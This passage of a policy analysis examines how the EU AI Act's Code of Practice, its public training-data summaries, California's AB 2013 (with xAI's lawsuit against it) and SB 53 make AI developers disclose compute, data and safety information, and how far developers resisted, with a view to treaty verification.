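Developers of open-source models can often skip this documentation. To qualify, they must release the model under a free and open licence, make no money from it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. Anyone who downloads the weights can examine the model's parameters and architecture, so the exemption makes sense for those, but it makes less sense for compute, tokens and hardware-days, which the weights do not reveal. A developer that gives its model away can therefore keep these figures more private than one that sells access. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models, so it would not help anyone training at the scale a treaty is likely to restrict.

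### What changed between the draft and the final form

The Code went through several drafts, and the changes give some idea of which facts were contentious. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already contained a version of the form. Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, who led the group on transparency, introduced the draft's transparency section.

The largest cut concerns architecture. In the draft, developers of models with systemic risk had to describe the architecture in detail and specify where it departed from standard designs. Competitors would most want to know about those departures, because the standard parts are already in the research literature. The final form has only the 20-word description for all models, including those with systemic risk.

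The final form also added coarser numbers for training compute (its order of magnitude), tokens (one significant figure) and training time (ranges). The draft already had ranges for parameters, but it had only a single entry, to two significant figures, for each of training compute, tokens, training days and hardware-days. Anyone entitled to see one of these numbers would have seen it at that precision.

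The final form also relaxed several smaller requirements. Developers no longer have to identify which of their products and services supplied user data for training. If they built on another company's model, they name it but need not attach or link to its documentation. They keep old versions of the form for ten years from the model's launch, rather than from its withdrawal from the market as the draft had proposed.

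Some changes did not favour developers. The recommended length for describing the training process rose from 200 words to 400, though the answer now includes a topic that the draft treated separately. The draft's commitment on requests covered only "strictly necessary" items from the form or, alternatively, other necessary information. The final commitment drops "strictly", although the introduction to the chapter keeps it.

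The form also lost its section on systemic-risk models, which covered system architecture, adversarial testing, evaluations and how the developer had adapted the model after its main training. The form became less revealing partly because the final Code moved this material, which was the most sensitive, to its Safety and Security chapter. Annex XI still requires these descriptions.

These cuts are weak evidence of what developers could not bear to disclose, because the drafts do not record who asked for each change, and a drafter might drop an item because it was useless or duplicated another. The coarser figures are better evidence, since the only obvious reason to give a national authority a vaguer number is to limit what it learns. But the AI Office kept the precise version, so whoever pressed for the change seems to have cared more about how many people saw the figure than about whether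 a regulator could see it.

### Notice of the largest runs

Developers complete the form by the time they launch a model, which is too late to stop a training run. Under a separate rule, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the provider must then notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets the deadline at two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will.

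The second condition brings the deadline forward. The Commission reasons that a company has to allocate chips before a large run, so it can work out the total compute in advance. In its guidelines, the Commission therefore expects providers to estimate compute before the main training run begins and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is over the threshold. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep track of its compute and notify the Commission later if the total is going to exceed the threshold.

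The EU sets no minimum period between the notice and the training run. A company that started training a week after settling its budget could notify the Commission a week into the run. The American proposal of September 2024 would have covered plans for the next six months, though it also left room for late notices.

The notice contains the estimated compute to two significant figures and a description of how the provider arrived at it. The guidelines do not require a start date, location, parameter count or data. The estimate has to be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30 per cent, so a reported 2.3 × 10^25 could mean an actual figure between 1.6 and 3.0 × 10^25. A provider could also honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 for a run that used 1.2 × 10^25, and the run would then be over the threshold but unreported until the provider noticed.

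Even a rough figure is sensitive before training begins, and the description of how it was calculated could reveal more. A provider that used the hardware formula might give the number of chips and the weeks it expected to run them, which would let a reader estimate when training would end.

The European Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, research that only informed its staff, and the training of a larger model from which it distilled the new one. These exclusions spare developers from reporting their exploratory research, which may be more secret than the final run. They would leave a gap in a treaty, because a country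 could put most of its computing into research and large parent models and declare only the small final model.

A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The argument should include actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding anything else that bears on capability, such as the architecture, number of parameters, amount of data and training techniques. A provider that followed this advice would give the regulator more information about its design than the notice does, perhaps before training had finished, in return for lighter duties. Such a case would be useful evidence of the exposure providers tolerate, but no public case is known.

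The number of models that providers have notified is also unknown. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have published a list or a count. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) states that only a few very powerful models met the criteria in September 2025, but that indicates how many models should have been on the list, not how many notices the Commission received. Providers also need not send a new notice for each version, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as further development of the same model.

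The duty is also limited to companies that put models on the European market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A model that a laboratory trained for its own use and never offered in Europe would seem to be exempt. A treaty that restricted training could not make that exception, because such models may be a developer's most capable.

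### Safety reports for the most capable models

A provider that notifies the Commission must also set up a Safety and Security Framework within four weeks, according to Latham & Watkins' summary of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The framework describes how the company identifies systemic risks, which levels of risk it will accept and what it does to stay within them. The provider must also have the framework in place at least two weeks before launch, and must tell the AI Office about it.

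Before launch, the provider sends the AI Office a Model Report containing details of the model's design, the results of the risk assessment and any available reports from outside evaluators or security auditors. For these models, Annex XI also requires a detailed description of the evaluations, with criteria, metrics and results, and of any red-team tests. Where applicable, the provider must also explain how the software components fit together and how it fine-tuned the model.

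The AI Office receives the Model Report without having to ask for it, while the results are still recent. A model's weaknesses matter most in the weeks around launch, when attackers have just gained access and the developer may not have fixed everything. A developer that shares an honest Model Report therefore accepts more security exposure than one that keeps a completed form on file. The commercial exposure may be smaller, because a rival cannot learn how to build the model from evaluation results.

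The provider must update the report if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, and to national authorities where relevant. The European Commission counts major security breaches, including theft of the model's weights, as serious incidents. A developer might prefer to keep such a theft from its customers and investors, so this duty can expose facts unrelated to how the model works.

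Providers publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so people outside the AI Office cannot easily tell how much detail the full reports contain. A company can describe its evaluation methods at length and still leave out a result that would alarm a regulator. Latham & Watkins note that the Code gives providers some leeway in how they carry out its measures.

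### Who signed the Code

According to Euronews, the Commission announced on August 1, 2025, that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral AI. In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies as full signatories, including those six and Anthropic. Accexible had been on the list in April 2026 but was no longer there in September.

Meta refused to sign. According to Euronews, it objected that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong course. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Outlook Business (2025), citing Reuters, reported that xAI considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. Neither reported explanation mentions trade secrets, although xAI later relied on them in its lawsuit against California. Google, which did warn publicly about exposing trade secrets, signed the whole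 Code.

xAI's choice is curious. The chapter it accepted requires safety reports before launch, while the transparency chapter mostly requires a form that regulators see only on request. A company worried about immediate exposure to the AI Office would have done the reverse. One explanation is that xAI guards its training methods and data more closely than its test results, which would fit its conduct in California. But companies could not sign individual commitments within a chapter, and xAI may simply have objected to the principle of the other two.

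Both companies are still bound by the law despite refusing to sign. Latham & Watkins explain that providers outside the Code must show the AI Office how they comply by other means. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that a company that opts out of a chapter loses the easier route to proving compliance on that subject. Signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow the Code, and to take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Meta still has to document its compute for any model that the Act covers, but it has not promised to do so at the Code's level of precision.

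A signature is modest evidence of the exposure a developer can bear, because the law already compelled most of the disclosure and signing brought a regulator's goodwill with little extra burden. But Annex XI doesn't mention two significant figures or hardware-days, and the developers that signed agreed to record both. Most signed knowing that a foreign regulator would soon be able to demand these records, and the largest had not withdrawn a month after the regulator gained that power.

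The signatories include most of the leading American developers and Mistral AI, Europe's best-known developer. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are among China's leading developers, are not signatories, although a treaty between the United States and China would require declarations from them too.

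## July 2025 onward: public summaries of training data

Developers keep most of what they document under the Code of Practice in their own files until the AI Office requests it. But Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", which anyone can read, including competitors. Open-source developers must publish the summary too, although they can often skip the documentation for regulators.

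The summary is mainly for copyright holders who want to know whether a developer trained on their work. According to a recital, one of the explanatory passages that open an EU law, it should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed" and should take trade secrets into account. The Commission published the official template for the summary on July 24, 2025, nine days before the duty began. Unlike the Code, the template is compulsory, so Meta and xAI could not avoid it by declining to sign. The Commission based its first proposals partly on more than 430 responses to a consultation, and 111 developers, rights holders and others then commented, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

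### The fields of the template

Developers first tick a size band for each kind of data. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so the middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range. The top bands for other data start at a billion images and a million hours of audio or video. By contrast, the AI Office can request the amount of training data to two significant figures.

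A competitor can learn little from these bands. Even if it knew that a dense model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, it could work out from a tick in the top text band only that the model had fewer than about 200 billion parameters.

The template then covers each source of data separately, in very different detail:

| Source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" one and a link to it, with a general description of the rest |
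| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether the developer has any such licences, and for which kinds of data |
| Other private datasets | Names only if the public already knows them, otherwise a general description |
| Websites the developer scraped | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the dates of collection, the types of site, and the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content |
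| User data | Whether the developer used any, which products it came from and what kinds of data it included |
| Synthetic data | The names of any general-purpose models on the market that produced it, and some information about other models that did |
| Anything else, such as scanned books | A description in words |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its kind that the developer used. At most 33 text datasets can qualify, and usually far fewer will. Many developers use Common Crawl, a huge free archive of web pages. If it supplied 95 per cent of a developer's public text, only one other dataset could be large enough to need naming. The threshold also rises with the total, so a developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text would not have to name a dataset of 290 billion tokens.

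The field for scraped websites is the most demanding. A developer whose crawler (a program that visits web pages and copies them) took content from ten million domains would apparently have to list a million of them. Smaller companies list the top 5 per cent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this requirement. The requirement applies only to sites that the developer scraped itself or had someone scrape for it. Pages obtained through Common Crawl belong under public datasets, so a developer can shorten its list by using archives made by others.

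### How the Commission weighed trade secrets

The amount of detail depends partly on what rights holders can already find out. A publisher that has licensed its archive knows about the deal, so the public entry can be brief. The Commission wanted more detail about scraping because it involves no contract, and a website's owner may have no other way to learn of it. Naming a public dataset reveals only that the developer used it.

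A competitor could gain most from disclosures about private datasets, because a developer may have found a valuable source that nobody else uses. The template lets the developer leave such a source unnamed if the deal is not public.

The European Commission also doesn't require developers to disclose the "exact mix and composition" of the data. Developers give one size band for all their text, so a reader cannot tell how much of it was computer code or how much came from licensed books. They must describe in general terms how they remove illegal material, but they don't have to describe how they select data to make the model more capable. A developer may also give its best sources more weight by training on them several times and on the rest only once, but the size bands don't show this because they measure the data before training starts.

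Without rules on synthetic data, a developer could train an unreleased model on sensitive sources, use that model to write new training text, and describe only the new text. To close this loophole, the template calls for a general description of the unreleased model's training data, if the developer knows it and rights holders may need it. The EU's rules on training compute do not close the equivalent loophole.

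Rights holders who cannot find their site in a summary can ask the developer whether it scraped a particular domain. The Commission recommends that developers answer, but they can decline.

### A slow first year

A developer must publish its summary by the day the model goes on the European market. If it trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. For models released before August 2, 2025, the deadline is August 2, 2027, and developers may omit information they no longer have if they explain the gaps. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office checks whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but not whether particular works were in the training data.

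The leading developers mostly ignored the template while they could not be fined. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the duty began, and Google launched Gemini 3 in November. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, both companies published only very brief descriptions of their data, much as they had for earlier models. Mistral included a short section in its technical documentation. By March 2026, the large developers had still not published summaries for Gemini, Claude or the GPT models, and open-source developers were ahead of them, according to Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026).

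OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is dated July 29, 2026, four days before enforcement began and more than three months after the model reached the European market. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) followed a day later. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding more to the prospect of a fine than to the duty to publish.

The main study of compliance comes from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin. It grades the summaries with a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 7, 2026) reported 39 summaries, and 20 models that seemed to need one but had none. AIAL's later count, in *GPAI Training Transparency*, was 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

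By that count, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia and Mistral have each published at least one summary. In August, AIAL could find one from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek have since published summaries. AIAL lists none from Alibaba, Moonshot or IBM, although IBM signed the Code.

Google accounts for 14 of the 46 models without a summary, Anthropic for six and OpenAI for four. These figures are preliminary and may be too high, because one summary can cover several versions of a model. For example, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which AIAL acknowledges could be legitimate if Luna is the base model for Sol. The researchers may also have missed some summaries, since they had to follow several links to reach some of those they found.

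AIAL grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. Of the 64 it has graded, the best are from small or publicly funded developers such as the French company Pleias, which got A+ on both measures, and the Swiss AI Initiative. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's grades are about the same or slightly worse, and Google's are slightly better. Microsoft's summary for Phi-4 got the lowest grades, D for transparency and F for usefulness. The high grades show that a developer can complete the template in detail, but OpenAI might lose more by doing so than Pleias does, because a developer that trains on open data and promotes its openness has few secrets about its training data to protect.

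### What the large developers wrote

OpenAI ticked the top size band for text, images, audio and video in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). The only dataset it named was Common Crawl, without a link or a version. Common Crawl releases new versions as it collects more pages, and anyone who knew which one OpenAI used could look up its contents.

When asked whether it had licensed data from rights holders, OpenAI added a box marked "Other" instead of ticking yes or no. It wrote that it enters into "broad partnerships", some of which may include access to archives. It named its crawler, GPTBot, and said its crawling ran from about 2018 to December 2025. The template requires domain names, but OpenAI listed types of sites instead, such as patent repositories, legal resources and "region-specific portals".

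The entries on synthetic data are more informative. OpenAI used its own models, including GPT-5.4, along with specialised internal and outside models that it did not name, to produce examples for subjects, languages and tasks where training data is scarce. It also had experienced professionals create data that represents real office work. OpenAI thus confirmed in an official document what competitors had probably guessed.

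Anthropic published its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on July 23, 2026, the day it released the model. It ticked the top size bands for text and images, reported no audio or video, and answered yes to the question about licensed data. Like OpenAI, it named Common Crawl and its own crawler, ClaudeBot, but it described other datasets only as "specialized" ones available through platforms like GitHub and Hugging Face.

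For domain names, Anthropic gave types of site and "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net". A copyright holder can learn almost nothing from this, since a large share of websites use one of those endings. For synthetic data, Anthropic gave types of model, although the template requires names. It did disclose that it may train on data from its employees' use of internal models, and that some of its data came from physical texts it had acquired.

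The dates may be the most useful part for a competitor, because they show roughly how close to release each company was still adding data. Anthropic was still acquiring some data for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the month of its release. OpenAI stopped collecting data for GPT-5.5 by February 2026, about two months before launch. The dates do not show when the main training run ended for either model.

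Other developers were vague in different places. Maynard, who keeps a dataset of the summaries, found that Google answered only three of the six questions about sources, and that Microsoft sometimes wrote prose where the template called for yes or no. AIAL criticised Google for covering whole families of models in one document, and Mistral for not naming its crawler, whose name website owners need in order to block it. xAI's section on illegal content described no measures for removing child sexual abuse material. As of August, AIAL had found no provider that listed the specific websites it crawled.

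### California's version

California's AB 2013, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, has required similar statements since January 1, 2026. It applies to any generative AI system released since January 1, 2022 that the public in California can use, including free ones. It sets no minimum size and has no general exemption for open models. It exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, systems that operate aircraft, and systems that only federal bodies can use for defence and national security.

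California requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics the summary must address. Several resemble the EU's fields: the number of data points (in ranges if the developer prefers), personal information, synthetic data and the dates of collection.

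On paper, some of California's requirements go further than the EU's. Developers must give the "sources or owners of the datasets", and the law makes no exception for small datasets or private deals. They must also say how the datasets serve the system's purpose, when they first used them, and whether and why they cleaned or modified the data. A competitor would find honest, specific answers more useful than the EU's size bands.

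But California sets no template or level of detail, so developers have answered in general terms. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed a few broad sources for all its systems: public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's statement also lists broad categories, including public internet data and material from third parties. Neither statement would help an illustrator find out whether a particular drawing was in the data.

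AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. According to Popular AI, legislative staff expected the state to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to do so.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. Its fullest account of how disclosure would harm it is in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which asked the court to block the law while the case continued. The company claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them.

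xAI argues that if it revealed its list of data sources, competitors would "immediately move to acquire the sources they are missing". In its example, many developers train on court websites for legal data, but some may also use less obvious collections, such as Justia or the Government Publishing Office. xAI adds that even a combination of public sources can be a trade secret if nobody else has thought of it. It also argues that disclosing the sizes of its datasets would help rivals find gaps in their own data, and that disclosing its cleaning methods would reveal which data it thinks improves a model most.

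The argument about sources is the strongest, because a competitor could act on a source's name within days. The argument about size is weaker, since the law accepts general ranges. xAI's cleaning methods may well be valuable, but the law's list of topics covers only whether a developer cleaned its data and for what purpose. xAI replies to such objections that the list is open-ended, so the state could demand more. In a footnote, it said the limited statement it had already posted was a precaution, and warned of a "material risk" that California would find the statement insufficient.

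xAI made three constitutional claims. The first is that forced publication takes its property without compensation. The company also argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that terms such as "high-level summary" are too vague to obey.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. PPC Land reports that he accepted xAI's right to sue because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But on the merits, he wrote that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Courts can let companies file precise descriptions of their secrets under seal, since a public filing would destroy the secrecy.

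The decision on the speech claim was closer, judging by the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy. Bernal treated the summaries as information about a product, which governments can require more easily than political speech, and thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use them. But Bernal found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this claim later, if evidence showed that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that the law required more than necessary. The vagueness claim failed for now, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint.

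xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a free-speech institute at Columbia University summarises its own brief in support of disclosure, which argues that the law does not appear to impose an undue burden. xAI responded in September that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals.

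The court heard the case on November 18, 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the court publishes one, and developers must keep publishing summaries in the meantime. The appeal concerns only the temporary block, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling on compelled speech could endanger other disclosure laws.

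### Too thin, or too revealing

Rights holders and their allies had expected more from the EU. Open Future, which had published its own proposal for the template, wanted exact figures for the size and composition of datasets. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it welcomed the range of sources that the final template covers but complained that the Commission had "watered down" the detail. Copyright holders had similarly complained that the draft Code of Practice set the bar "so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" in enforcing their rights (Fortune, 2025).

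Rights holders can't easily enforce their rights without knowing who has infringed them. A photographer who reads that a model was trained on over a billion images from "publicly available sources" learns almost nothing about whether their own pictures were used. AIAL points out that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, yet Anthropic's public summary gives no information about the domains the company scraped. Even a complete list of domains would not identify individual works.

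In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) partly blame the policies themselves. They compare the policies to nutrition labels and argue that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on what makes a disclosure effective. If they are right, longer summaries would not necessarily be more useful.

Developers reply that details about data are among the few things that still distinguish their models. Reuters' *Analysis-EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) called training data one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. The argument is plausible, because the leading developers buy similar chips and read the same published research, while a good private source can stay exclusive for years. It justifies hiding the data mixture, the filters and the names of unusual suppliers. It is much less convincing as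 a reason to hide which version of Common Crawl a developer used, since any competitor can download it.

Copyright lawsuits can reveal details that public summaries leave out. In one case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used in training. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge thought it "rather fanciful" that there were no others. Courts often protect this information with orders that let the other side see it but not share it. xAI's motion cites one such order, from a case against OpenAI, to argue that dataset information is valuable. These orders also suggest that developers can show sensitive information to an opponent under strict conditions, although courts give them little choice.

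### Where developers stopped

The summaries are good evidence that large developers can tolerate publishing a few facts: that they train on more than 10 trillion tokens, what their crawlers are called, when they collected their data, and that they use their own models to generate more. Anthropic has published at least nine summaries and continues to publish them for new models. But disclosing most of these facts does developers little harm, and the European Commission had already removed from the template those that would do more.

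The domain list is the most informative field because developers could not complete it honestly without revealing something new. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave descriptions instead, even though enforcement was days away and the fines could be large. Risking a penalty to withhold the list is better evidence of a limit on the exposure they can bear than any public warning about trade secrets.

It is less clear what they were protecting. A list of scraped sites would help competitors find data, as xAI argues, but it would also help publishers identify developers to sue. Fear of lawsuits would explain AIAL's finding that none of the data sources now at issue in AI training lawsuits appeared in the summaries. Some developers may also have found the requirement unclear, or expected the AI Office to accept a vague answer.

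The motive matters for a treaty. A developer that fears copyright claims might give the same list to an inspector who had no interest in copyright and a strict duty of secrecy. One that fears for its competitive advantage would worry about who else might read the inspector's report, especially if a rival state could. An inspector who only wanted to check training compute could avoid the problem, because that check requires the number of tokens but not the names of websites.

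AIAL, citing the news outlet Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is investigating whether the summaries comply with the law. The investigation may soon provide a better test of how much disclosure developers can bear. If the office insists on the domain lists and developers publish them, much of the present vagueness was a matter of convenience. If developers instead pay fines, go to court or keep models out of Europe, they will have shown that they consider naming their sources worse than any of those.

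## September 2025 onward: safety reports under California's SB 53

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, covers the harm those models could do and how developers try to prevent it. It has applied since January 2026.

The law drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can check their claims. The law provides for much more company-designed risk management and disclosure than government checking.

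### Who has to report

*California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

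Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Developers can ignore risks from lawful activity of the federal government, which seems to include most military uses.

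### What the public sees and what the state sees

Developers publish some of their reports and send others confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services.

| Report | Who must make it | Deadline | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review, with material changes published within 30 days | Anyone |
| Transparency report: basic facts | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Anyone |
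| Transparency report: summary of risk assessments | Large frontier developers | The same | Anyone |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |

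If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

In the framework, a developer must explain how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does about them and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally. Developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, but the law then requires them to follow what they wrote.

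The basic part of the transparency report gives the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions, almost all of which a customer could find out anyway. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in a system card, the document many developers already publish with each new model.

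A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so a model that only its own staff use needs no transparency report. The quarterly summaries fill part of this gap because they cover unreleased models. The EU's rules seem to exempt such models, which makes the summaries the most interesting part of the law for a treaty. They may still contain little detail, because the developer designs the assessments, writes the summaries and can choose its own timetable.

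Incident reports contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Developers must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it results in death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. Under the EU's rules, a major theft of weights is a serious incident whether or not such harm follows.

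The attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement or failing to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest developer classed as large, while the EU's maximum is at least 3 per cent. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold also have duties, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

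### Risk management without the recipe

SB 53 requires developers to explain which dangers they test for, what they found and how they responded. It does not require them to disclose a model's training compute, parameter count, architecture or data mixture to the public or the state. Those are the facts a competitor would value most, and the EU's documentation covers most of them.

A developer that publishes a transparency report because SB 53 requires it does reveal that the model took more than 10^26 operations to train. This is only a lower limit. A dense model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens would reach it, as would one with two trillion parameters and just over eight trillion tokens, or any larger training run. Even the lower limit is uncertain for a given model, because developers also publish system cards for smaller models that the law does not cover.

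California's law therefore depends on a compute threshold but doesn't require developers to declare their compute. A developer that wrongly concluded it was under 10^26 operations would file nothing, and the state would have no figure to check. The legislators seem to have noticed this problem, since they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year and to aim for ones that outsiders can verify. Under a treaty that limited training, an inspector would need the compute figure first and could manage without the account of risk management that California requires.

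SB 53 also doesn't require a company to tell anyone that it has started a training run, even though a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training with the intention of passing the threshold. The Commerce Department's survey and the EU's notification rule, by contrast, both covered unfinished runs.

### The redaction rule

A developer can redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 only as far as necessary to protect its trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety, or US national security, or to comply with another state or federal law.

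A developer that redacts information must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, so that readers know roughly what is missing and why. It must do this only as far as the reason for the redaction allows, because a full explanation could reveal the secret. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

Until somebody objects, the developer alone decides what to redact. The state does not approve redactions in advance, and the developer does not have to send it the full text. The five-year rule preserves the evidence in case the attorney general later argues that a redaction was unnecessary.

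Californians can normally request government documents under the Public Records Act, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries about internal use and reports from employees. American trade associations wanted similar assurance from the Commerce Department in 2024. The Office of Emergency Services must also restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to see them.

The office or the attorney general may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but the developer cannot stop them. The clause that allows this does not mention the summaries about internal use, so a developer can expect fewer people to read those.

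A developer may seldom need to redact anything. The redaction rule applies to text that the developer wrote and then removed. Since the law sets no level of detail, a company can write a general sentence instead of a specific one without justifying what it left out. The number of redactions would therefore be a poor measure of what companies are protecting.

### What legislators removed on the way

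SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) reports that SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits, build a "kill switch" for their models and face clearer legal liability for harm. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) adds that it would have banned some deployments and created a dedicated regulatory board. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general see a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request.

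OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of California's members of Congress also intervened. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, writing that it could curtail innovation.

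Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a much smaller bill, mainly about protecting whistleblowers and creating a public computing cluster. In July he added the transparency rules, which he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The July draft also brought back audits in a milder form. From 2030, large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety protocols.

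According to a July analysis for the California State Assembly, the draft also let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer and extended whistleblower protections to contractors. A September analysis for the Assembly mentions amendments "to address opposition concerns". The final law drops the audits. The Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, and the new whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

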